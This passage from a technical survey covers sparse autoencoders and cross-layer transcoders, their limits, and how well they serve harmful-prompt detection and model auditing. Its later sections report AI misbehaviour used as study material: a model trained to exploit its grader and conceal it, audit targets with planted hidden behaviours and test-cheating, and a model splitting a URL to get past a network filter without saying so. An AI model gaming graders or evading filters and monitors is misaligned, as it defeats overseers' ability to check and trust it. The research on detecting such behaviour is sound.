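The notation $W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}$ hides a large cost, because there is a separate decoder for every pair of layers. In a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, with 26 layers and 2,304 dimensions, latents in the first layer need 26 decoders, those in the second need 25, and so on down to 1, which makes 351. With 16,384 latents per layer, each decoder has about 37.7 million weights:

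| | Encoders | Decoders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate transcoders | 1.0 billion | 1.0 billion | 2.0 billion |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 1.0 billion | 13.2 billion | 14.2 billion |

The CLT has more than five times as many weights as the language model. Doubling the number of layers would nearly quadruple the decoder weights.

For the Gemma 3 collection, McDougall and colleagues limited this growth in several ways. Their software skipped inactive latents, so the computation grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers rather than its square. Skipping latents doesn't reduce the number of weights, which they split across many chips. They also started from dictionaries they had already trained for single layers. Working from the earliest layer up, they picked latents and excluded the most similar ones in later layers to avoid including the same concept twice. They then began training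 with a high L0 and lowered it over 50,000 steps.

Even so, they trained CLTs only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, they trained crosscoders on four layers instead. Each crosscoder latent reads one layer and reconstructs only that layer and later ones, so it can't use information from a later layer to describe an earlier one.

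Training a CLT takes less compute than its number of weights suggests. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT for Gemma 2 2B with 2 million latents in total, trained on a billion tokens, would take about 210 hours on one H100 chip at 50% efficiency, or roughly 1% of the compute used to train the model. For Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million latents and 3 billion tokens, they estimate about 3,800 hours. With equal training compute, their CLTs did as well as separate transcoders or better, depending on the measure, because they needed far fewer latents to reach the same quality.

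### What circuit tracing leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues use a CLT to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the model arrived at one output on one prompt:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record which latents fire.
2. Replace each MLP's output with the CLT's reconstruction, and add back the difference between the two as a constant.
3. Hold the attention patterns and the rescaling at the values they had on this prompt.
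4. Draw an arrow from each active latent, input token and added constant to every later latent or output it affects, weighted by its contribution.
5. Remove the parts that contribute least to the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the share of behaviour explained by 20%.

The constants from step 2 appear in the graph as error nodes, which represent the unreconstructed part of the activation, whatever it consists of. These nodes have arrows going out but none coming in, so any explanation that reaches one stops there.

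The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, with 88 active on an average token, and left 11.5% of the MLP outputs unexplained. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, with 235 active, and left 21.7% unexplained.

A more demanding test leaves out the error nodes and replaces every MLP with the CLT while the model runs. In the 18-layer model, this left the most likely next token unchanged on 50% of prompts. The test used only tokens that the original model had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases. CLTs may do better in other kinds of model. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* reports that they recovered 82–89% of the original performance of the protein model ESM2.

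Ameisen and colleagues score the graphs in two ways. Completeness is the average share of a node's input that comes from latents and tokens instead of error nodes, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output. Replacement is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error node. Errors accumulate along a path, so replacement is usually much lower than completeness. If every node gets 90% of its input from latents or tokens, only $0.9^4$, or about 66%, of the influence avoids error nodes over four steps.

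CLTs help partly by shortening the paths. In one example, the model is given "Zagreb:Croatia" and has to name the country that goes with Copenhagen. Separate transcoders produced a chain of seven latents for Copenhagen, which the CLT merged into latents in layer 1. On another prompt, switching from separate transcoders to a CLT raised the replacement score from 0.37 to 0.61 and the completeness score from 0.78 to 0.80.

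In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same team wrote that its graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Most of its published case studies come from that quarter.

Ameisen and colleagues describe several kinds of failure. When they gave Haiku a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace why the model refused. Graphs also show only active latents, although the explanation can depend on a latent being inactive. For example, Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, and familiar names switch them off. To explain why the model invents an answer about a person it doesn't know, a researcher must already suspect that these latents are relevant and ask why they were inactive.

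Step 3 causes another large gap, because the method takes the attention pattern as an input and doesn't explain it. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally", the graph has an arrow from the first "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. For multiple-choice questions, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model identified B as correct.

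### Shortcuts that the model doesn't take

A CLT can also reproduce a model's outputs while leaving out a step the model used to compute them. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this on a tiny network built by hand, so the correct circuit was known. The network's first layer checks whether the inputs in each of two pairs differ, and its second layer combines the two results. The CLT reconstructed both layers' outputs perfectly, but it learned to predict them directly from the inputs, with no active latents in the second layer, so it missed the intermediate step.

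The penalty encourages such shortcuts. Suppose a latent in layer 1 has a decoder column of length 1 for its own layer, and training adds another of length 1 for layer 2. Concatenated, the two columns have length $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. While the tanh is nearly linear, the penalty therefore rises by about 41%, whereas a separate latent in layer 2 would raise it by 100%. Once the tanh levels off, the extra column adds almost nothing to the penalty. This resembles absorption, except that a latent in an earlier layer replaces one in a later layer.

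It's less clear how often this happens in language models, where nobody knows the true circuit. The same study found cases in which a CLT and separate transcoders implied sharply different explanations of the same behaviour, but these cases don't show which explanation is right. A latent that writes to ten layers could represent a feature that persists across those layers, or it could skip nine intermediate steps.

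Ameisen and colleagues tested how faithfully the CLT-based copy matches the real model by changing latents and comparing the effects in each. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. When the team switched off single latents, the effects on later latents had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's predictions. The graphs are therefore useful for suggesting mechanisms, but researchers have to confirm them by experiment.

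### One sparsity budget for all layers

Some layers are much harder to reconstruct than others. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) allowed 10 active latents in each layer left less than 4% of the variance unexplained in the last layer but more than 40% in layers 15–19.

Cross-Layer TopK instead pools the latents of all 36 layers and keeps the 360 with the highest scores on each token. A latent's score is its value times the joint length of its decoder columns. Training moved the budget towards the difficult layers, with up to 14 active latents in layer 16 and fewer than one in the last layer. Each CLT had 32,768 latents per layer:

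| Method | Active latents | Variance unexplained | Dead latents | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Sharing the budget lowered the average error by only about half a percentage point. The error fell by 1.3 to 1.6 points in the five hardest layers but rose in the last nine. The replacement score rose by an average of 0.04 over 100 prompts. Because the number of active latents is fixed, the software can easily skip the inactive ones, which made each training step 2.9 times as fast as in the usual set-up.

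### Opening up attention

An attention head computes a score for each pair of tokens and then uses the scores to decide how much to copy from one token to the other. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain the scores in terms of latents. If $x_q$ is the residual stream at the token that is looking and $x_k$ the residual stream at the token it may look at, the score is $x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k$ for a fixed matrix $W_{QK}$. Writing each residual stream as an SAE's sum of latents gives

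$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, a'_j\,\big(d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j\big) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

where $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are latent values at the two tokens. If the values are 2 and 3 and the bracket is 0.5, that pair of latents adds 3 to the score. With 100 active latents at each token there are 10,000 pairs for every head, so the researchers list the largest terms first.

Researchers also need to know which heads carried each arrow in the graph. This is hard with transcoders because information can pass through a different head at every layer between two latents. With 10 heads per layer and the option of using none, there are $11^5$, or 161,051, possible routes through five layers. Kamath and colleagues therefore placed an SAE on the residual stream after every layer, so each arrow crosses only one layer. However, arrows through MLPs are then no longer linear and may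 hold only for the prompt being studied. They had also tried methods that keep transcoders or replace attention, but the errors built up over the layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that attend to the earlier "Sally" respond partly to names in general and partly to latents for the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle latents on the first "Sally", but only in the attention scores of the relevant heads, about 3–10% of all heads. Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and named generic aunts instead.

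For the multiple-choice question, the researchers found that the relevant heads respond to latents that mark an answer as correct. Moving these latents to another option changed Haiku's choice. But when they tried to trace how the model had worked out which answer was correct, they again reached error nodes. The method also explains scores one pair of tokens at a time, although a head's attention to one token depends on the other tokens' scores too. It therefore doesn't automatically show why a head gave the other tokens less attention.

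*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) takes a more thorough approach, replacing attention itself with sparse parts in a design called Lorsa. The motivation is attention superposition, the idea that a model spreads one attention behaviour over several heads and uses one head for several behaviours. Lorsa has thousands of small heads, but only a few are active on each token. Each head writes along a single direction, so its output has one strength, like a latent's. The researchers found cleaner and more specific versions of known heads, including induction heads, which continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, as in the "Aunt Sally" example.

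Two other studies take different approaches. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gives GPT-2 extra training to make its attention sparse, then trains CLTs on the result. Explaining 90% of the connections between latents took 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the ordinary GPT-2. The explanation is simpler, but it applies to the altered model. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for small, interpretable groups of directions in the space where heads compute their attention scores. It found such groups in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, for two mechanisms that earlier studies had identified.

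### Old faults in new dictionaries

Dead latents remain a problem, though their number depends on the training method. Zhuo and colleagues' JumpReLU version lost 41% of its latents even with the pre-act loss from Anthropic's January 2025 recipe. They found that many latents died if sparsity increased too quickly during training. The TopK versions, which used an adapted form of AuxK, lost about 3%.

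Splitting also occurs in cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a general "during" latent that fired on all of them. They found none, and the latents were more specific in larger CLTs. To deal with this, they group related latents by hand, which takes a lot of work and probably loses information. They also list absorption as a limitation, but none of these studies measured an absorption rate for CLTs or crosscoders.

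CLTs may miss more rare features than single-layer SAEs do. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million latents to cover every layer, while Templeton and colleagues used 34 million for a single layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and still had no latents for many London boroughs. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their dictionaries are too small to have a latent for every concept the model may know.

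The choice of sparsity method can make this worse. Zhuo and colleagues also tested a version of BatchTopK, which needs a fixed threshold for each latent after training. The usual estimate uses only batches in which the latent fired, and those tend to be batches where it fired strongly. This makes the thresholds too high, especially for rare latents, and the unexplained variance rose from 27.0% in training to 29.0% in use.

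Adding latents would reduce the error, but slowly. In Zhuo and colleagues' tests, each doubling of the number of latents lowered the unexplained variance by about 11%. If that trend continued, halving the 27% error would take about 76 times as many latents. The CLT they trained already has around 94 billion weights, compared with 8 billion in the model itself.

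## How much do the gaps matter in practice?

When GPT-4 was run on an autoencoder's reconstructions, it predicted text about as badly as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. But most people want to use autoencoders to help them detect harmful requests, audit models and explain odd behaviour, and an autoencoder with gaps might still be good at that. Since 2025, several groups have compared SAEs with simpler tools on such tasks.

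### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals such as spotting deception, they should already make possible something that simpler methods don't. The team counted a prompt as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model refused.

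The team expected SAEs to do well on prompts unlike the training examples. A linear probe on raw activations can pick up many incidental differences between harmful and harmless examples, and these may not hold elsewhere. A probe limited to a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to do so. The test set therefore came from different sources and used different jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to trick a model into answering:

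| | Training prompts | Unfamiliar test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | HarmBench | AdvBench |
| Harmless requests | Alpaca | Internal chat data and prompts that only look harmful |
| Jailbreaks | Four, including a role-play | Two others |
| Harmless tasks built around a harmful text | Count its words, or ignore it | Repeat it in capitals, or list synonyms |
| Number of examples | 4,046 | 3,850 |

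The researchers scored probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe on raw activations scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes on single latents did much worse and couldn't fit even the training set. Probes on about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

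The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of its latents. On familiar prompts, these did almost as well as probes on raw activations. On unfamiliar prompts, their AUC was 0.048 lower with the Gemma Scope dictionary and 0.039 lower with one trained further on chat data. An AUC of about 0.95 instead of 0.999 means that the probe ranks about one pair in 20 wrongly instead of one in 1,000.

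Smith and colleagues consider several explanations and suspect a mix of them. The dictionary may lack directions that matter for harmful intent, or represent them badly. It may also have latents for incidental differences, which a sparse probe can use as easily as relevant ones. Or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model.

The SAEs did help reveal a problem with the training data. A latent that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two original training sets, because Alpaca contained questions and the harmful examples were all instructions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the comparison. That also helped the linear probe, so the result slightly understates what the SAEs contributed.

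The team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. It cited other groups' negative results as well as its own, and speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs. It still kept them as a tool for debugging. Two of its members, McDougall and Conmy, published *Gemma Scope 2* later that year.

### A hundred more datasets

Results from a single task may not hold for others. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a headline made the front page. They used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. Each SAE probe used the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard methods, including logistic regression and a small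 neural network, applied to the raw activations.

The researchers asked what a practitioner would gain by having SAE probes available. For each task, they selected the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly when SAE probes were an option.

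They had expected SAEs to be more useful in difficult conditions:

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the labels flipped | SAE probe no better on average than logistic regression |
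| Changed prompts | Eight tasks, with changes such as translation | SAE probes often worse than logistic regression |

An SAE probe can fail on changed prompts because a latent it relies on covers only some forms of a concept. To detect the phrase "living room", one probe relied on a latent with an AUC of 0.99 in English. On French translations, the latent's AUC dropped to 0.64 because it doesn't fire on the French phrase. Removing less relevant latents from the probe improved the probe's score on this task by only 0.024, so spurious latents weren't the main problem.

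The choice of baseline also mattered. When all probes used only a prompt's last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. Using each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt raised that to 19.6% on a set of 60 tasks. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for SAEs with this method. But when Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline that learns which tokens to weight most, the SAEs' share fell to 8.7%. A stronger baseline also removed an apparent advantage in finding faulty data. A latent for ungrammatical text exposed many wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset, but logistic regression found them too. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes a pattern in which SAEs looked promising until the researchers found a strong baseline.

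Across eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, probes performed slightly better with the newer designs, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. The researchers present the study as one data point and acknowledge that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

### Could a perfect dictionary lose to a probe?

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, made a stronger version of that last point in response to the DeepMind results. Marks argued that even if SAEs split activations into understandable latents with nothing missing, sparse probes on those latents might not generalise much better than ordinary probes. On this view, the experiment tested the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they rely on a small set of sensible concepts, which could be false even if the dictionary were complete.

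A sparse probe on a dictionary's latents can do worse than a linear probe on the raw activation even when the dictionary isn't missing anything. Suppose a prompt's harmfulness is the sum of 100 independent features that vary equally and point at right angles to one another, and the dictionary has an exact latent for each. A sparse probe limited to 20 latents gives a score whose correlation with the true sum is only $\sqrt{20/100}$, or about 0.45. A linear probe on the raw activation needs just one direction, the sum of the 100 feature directions, to recover the total exactly.

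The team answered that its decision rested on many results. SAEs had failed on several practical tasks, had known faults such as absorption and missing features, and had few successes outside niche settings. The team also argued that a large gap implied a failure to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a real concept in the model or because the SAEs are bad. Only the second explanation would make the dictionary incomplete, so the team in effect conceded much of Marks's logical point. Its answer is stronger as a practical argument, because someone who needs to detect harmful prompts has little reason to prefer the weaker detector, whatever the cause.

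Marks's objection doesn't apply to the probes on reconstructions. A perfect dictionary would return the original activation, so a linear probe would do exactly as well on the reconstruction. The loss of 0.048 therefore shows that the reconstruction left out or distorted something relevant to harmful intent, but not how many features are missing or whether the missing part consists of features at all. Good probing results wouldn't prove completeness either, because Korznikov and colleagues found that probes perform nearly as well on partly random dictionaries as on trained ones.

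Marks also thought that many of these results should lower people's opinion of interpretability in general rather than of SAEs in particular, because there is less need to look inside the model if a plain classifier does the job. He thought a fairer test would let a person use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may rely on. This could matter when no labelled data separates two mechanisms, such as giving the answer the model believes and giving the answer it expects the user to believe. Another commenter doubted that such cases would come up often, since researchers could put the same effort into creating the data.

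The exchange ended with some agreement. Marks accepted a description of SAEs as a way to make partial sense of activations, more like a clustering algorithm than a method for finding the model's true directions. He noted that many people had hoped SAEs would provide more than this, an exhaustive and accurate list of what a model computes that could support claims about safety. Missing features matter most for this more ambitious use because they leave the list incomplete.

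### Finding concepts nobody thought to look for

All the tests so far start with a known concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this explains why SAEs do badly. If a researcher can name a concept and collect examples, there are many good ways to detect it, and the raw activation contains at least as much information as the reconstruction. Similarly, when Wu and others tested ways to steer a model towards 500 named concepts, asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than raising the value of an SAE latent. SAEs should be more useful when the concept is what the researcher wants to find out.

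One example is working out which qualities of a headline attract readers:

1. Train an SAE on embeddings of the headlines.
2. Select the latents whose values best predict the number of clicks.
3. Have a language model describe what each of these latents responds to, such as "economic inequality".
4. Label the headlines for that concept directly and test whether it predicts clicks.

In work that Movva led, this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than approaches such as topic models or asking a language model, and people rated them as more helpful. Step 4 makes faulty latents tolerable. Even if a latent misses half the headlines about inequality, the direct labels don't, and the researcher no longer needs the latent once they have the hypothesis. Missing latents are still a problem because a concept without one may never come up as a hypothesis, but they don't make the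 hypotheses that do come up any less sound.

The distinction between using SAEs to discover unknown concepts and using them to work with known ones may be too sharp. Peng, Movva and colleagues also mention some good results with known concepts, and acknowledge that others may consider tasks such as steering more important than discovery. The DeepMind team largely agreed that SAEs were most useful for discovery, but was unsure whether this justified making them the field's main focus.

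Auditing is the safety task closest to this kind of discovery. In an exercise that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers gave a model the objective of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers, and trained it to conceal this. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it. SAEs helped, as did studies of the model's behaviour and training data. But Marks, the exercise's first author, later wrote that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs, so the objective was easier to find without them than he had realised.

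In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea on a larger scale. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for one country's interests. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 investigate each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of a run, and the run succeeded if one was correct. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of target.

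They did make a difference for one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation. On one version of that model, the investigator succeeded in this many of its 16 runs:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 8 |
| Activation oracle, a model that describes activations in words | 14 |
| Varied openings for the target's replies | 15 |
| Varied text for the target to continue | 15 |

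Gaps in the dictionary can't explain all the failures. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a relevant clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding. A more complete dictionary wouldn't have helped there. It might have helped in other cases, because the SAE was trained for the original Llama model and may have had no latents for what later training added.

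### What auditors used in 2026

Some audits still use SAEs. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) compares sparse features across a panel of reference models. Developers also describe such work in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's testing.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an SAE trained on a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic picked latents for concepts on a prepared list, including deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and added others found during investigations. It ran these latents on samples of the model's training transcripts and flagged transcripts where a latent's peak activation was in the top 1% of a comparison set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts, and people reviewed the most worrying ones. In one, a latent for "strategic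 manipulation" fired while the model searched the file system for its task's grading criteria.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes a different set of tools. The company used trained probes to monitor training for known concerns such as dishonesty, and for most of the later training it ran them on every transcript. To investigate the transcripts the probes flagged, it mainly used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns an activation into a short description in words, though the investigator had other interpretability tools too. Using probes for known concepts and a more open-ended method for the rest fits the evidence from 2025.

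In one case, the model wasn't allowed direct internet access, but it split a web address into pieces to get past a filter. Its visible reasoning didn't mention the trick, but the NLA's description did. An NLA doesn't have a fixed list of latents, so it can describe a combination that no single latent represents, but it can also make things up. Anthropic warns that NLA descriptions aren't reliable readouts of the model's thoughts and, taken alone, show only that the model associates its situation with a concept. An SAE latent is easier to check because anyone can look up the other texts on which it fires.

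### Arguing from a latent that isn't there

How much damage a missing latent does depends on what the researcher wants to conclude:

| Use | Effect of a missing latent |
|---|---|
| Generating hypotheses | Some ideas never come up, but the others can still be tested |
| Looking for flaws in a dataset | Some flaws remain |
| Monitoring for a known behaviour | Some cases slip through, at a rate that labelled examples can reveal |
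| Arguing that a model lacks a trait | The conclusion may be false, and the dictionary gives no warning |

Failing to find a latent for something doesn't show that the model hasn't learned it. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Claude 3 Sonnet has heard of a certain London borough, finds no latent for it in the largest dictionary, and concludes that the model doesn't know the borough. The model can name every borough, but only about 60% of them had latents, so this reasoning would give the wrong answer for about 40%. The same reasoning is just as weak when the researcher is looking for a tendency to deceive, and in that case there is no list of right answers to expose the error.

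The argument needs a hidden premise, that the dictionary would have shown the trait if the model had it. Let $h$ be the probability of that and $p$ the researcher's initial probability that the model has the trait. If there are no false alarms, the probability after finding nothing is

$$\frac{p\,(1-h)}{p\,(1-h) + (1-p)}$$

With $p$ at 20%, the result depends heavily on $h$:

| Chance that the dictionary would show the trait | Probability of the trait after finding nothing |
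|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 60% | 9% |
| 95% | 1.2% |
| 99% | 0.2% |

For traits such as deception, nobody knows $h$. It could be low even if the dictionary reconstructs activations well, because the trait may be rare in the training text, as refusal was in the Pile. The relevant latent may also exist but fail to fire in some cases because of absorption, or the model may represent the trait at a layer that has no dictionary. Labels can also be misleading. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and Chawla, 2025) reports preliminary evidence that latents automatically labelled as "deception" rarely fired when models lied strategically.

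Checking more transcripts doesn't necessarily help. If each of ten transcripts gave a separate 60% chance of exposing the trait, finding nothing in any of them would cut the probability that the model has it from 20% to about 0.003%. But if the 60% is the chance that the dictionary has the right latent at all, every check will miss the trait when that latent is absent, so the probability stays at 9% however many transcripts are checked.

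If a latent fires and changing its value changes the model's behaviour as expected, that positive evidence remains valid no matter how many other latents are missing.

The April system card contains a more defensible argument from the absence of active latents. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview was told not to read certain database records, but it wrote a search that was too broad and returned the answer to its task. No concerning latents were active when the model wrote the search, which Anthropic took as a sign that this was an accident. Once the answer appeared, latents for cheating and for having privileged information fired strongly. The dictionary could therefore detect at least some kinds of cheating in that transcript, which makes the earlier lack of activity more informative. However, it could still have lacked a latent for planning to look at forbidden records, which is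 different from knowing that one has seen them.

A claim that a dictionary lacks a feature can be wrong if the search for it was incomplete. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* rightly distinguishes the chance that a latent means what its label says from the chance that an important feature has a latent at all. To estimate the second, it took 22 safety-related latents that Anthropic had listed for the dictionary with 1 million latents and found counterparts for only seven among those listed for the dictionary with 34 million. But a commenter objected that the published lists were incomplete and expected a full search to find more.

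To treat a dictionary's failure to reveal a trait as evidence that the trait is absent, researchers would have to measure $h$, for instance by planting a trait in copies of a model and counting how often the dictionary reveals it. *AuditBench* is close to such a test, although it measures the whole investigation, not just the dictionary. An estimate based on planted traits might also be too high for traits that arise on their own. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, so planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely.
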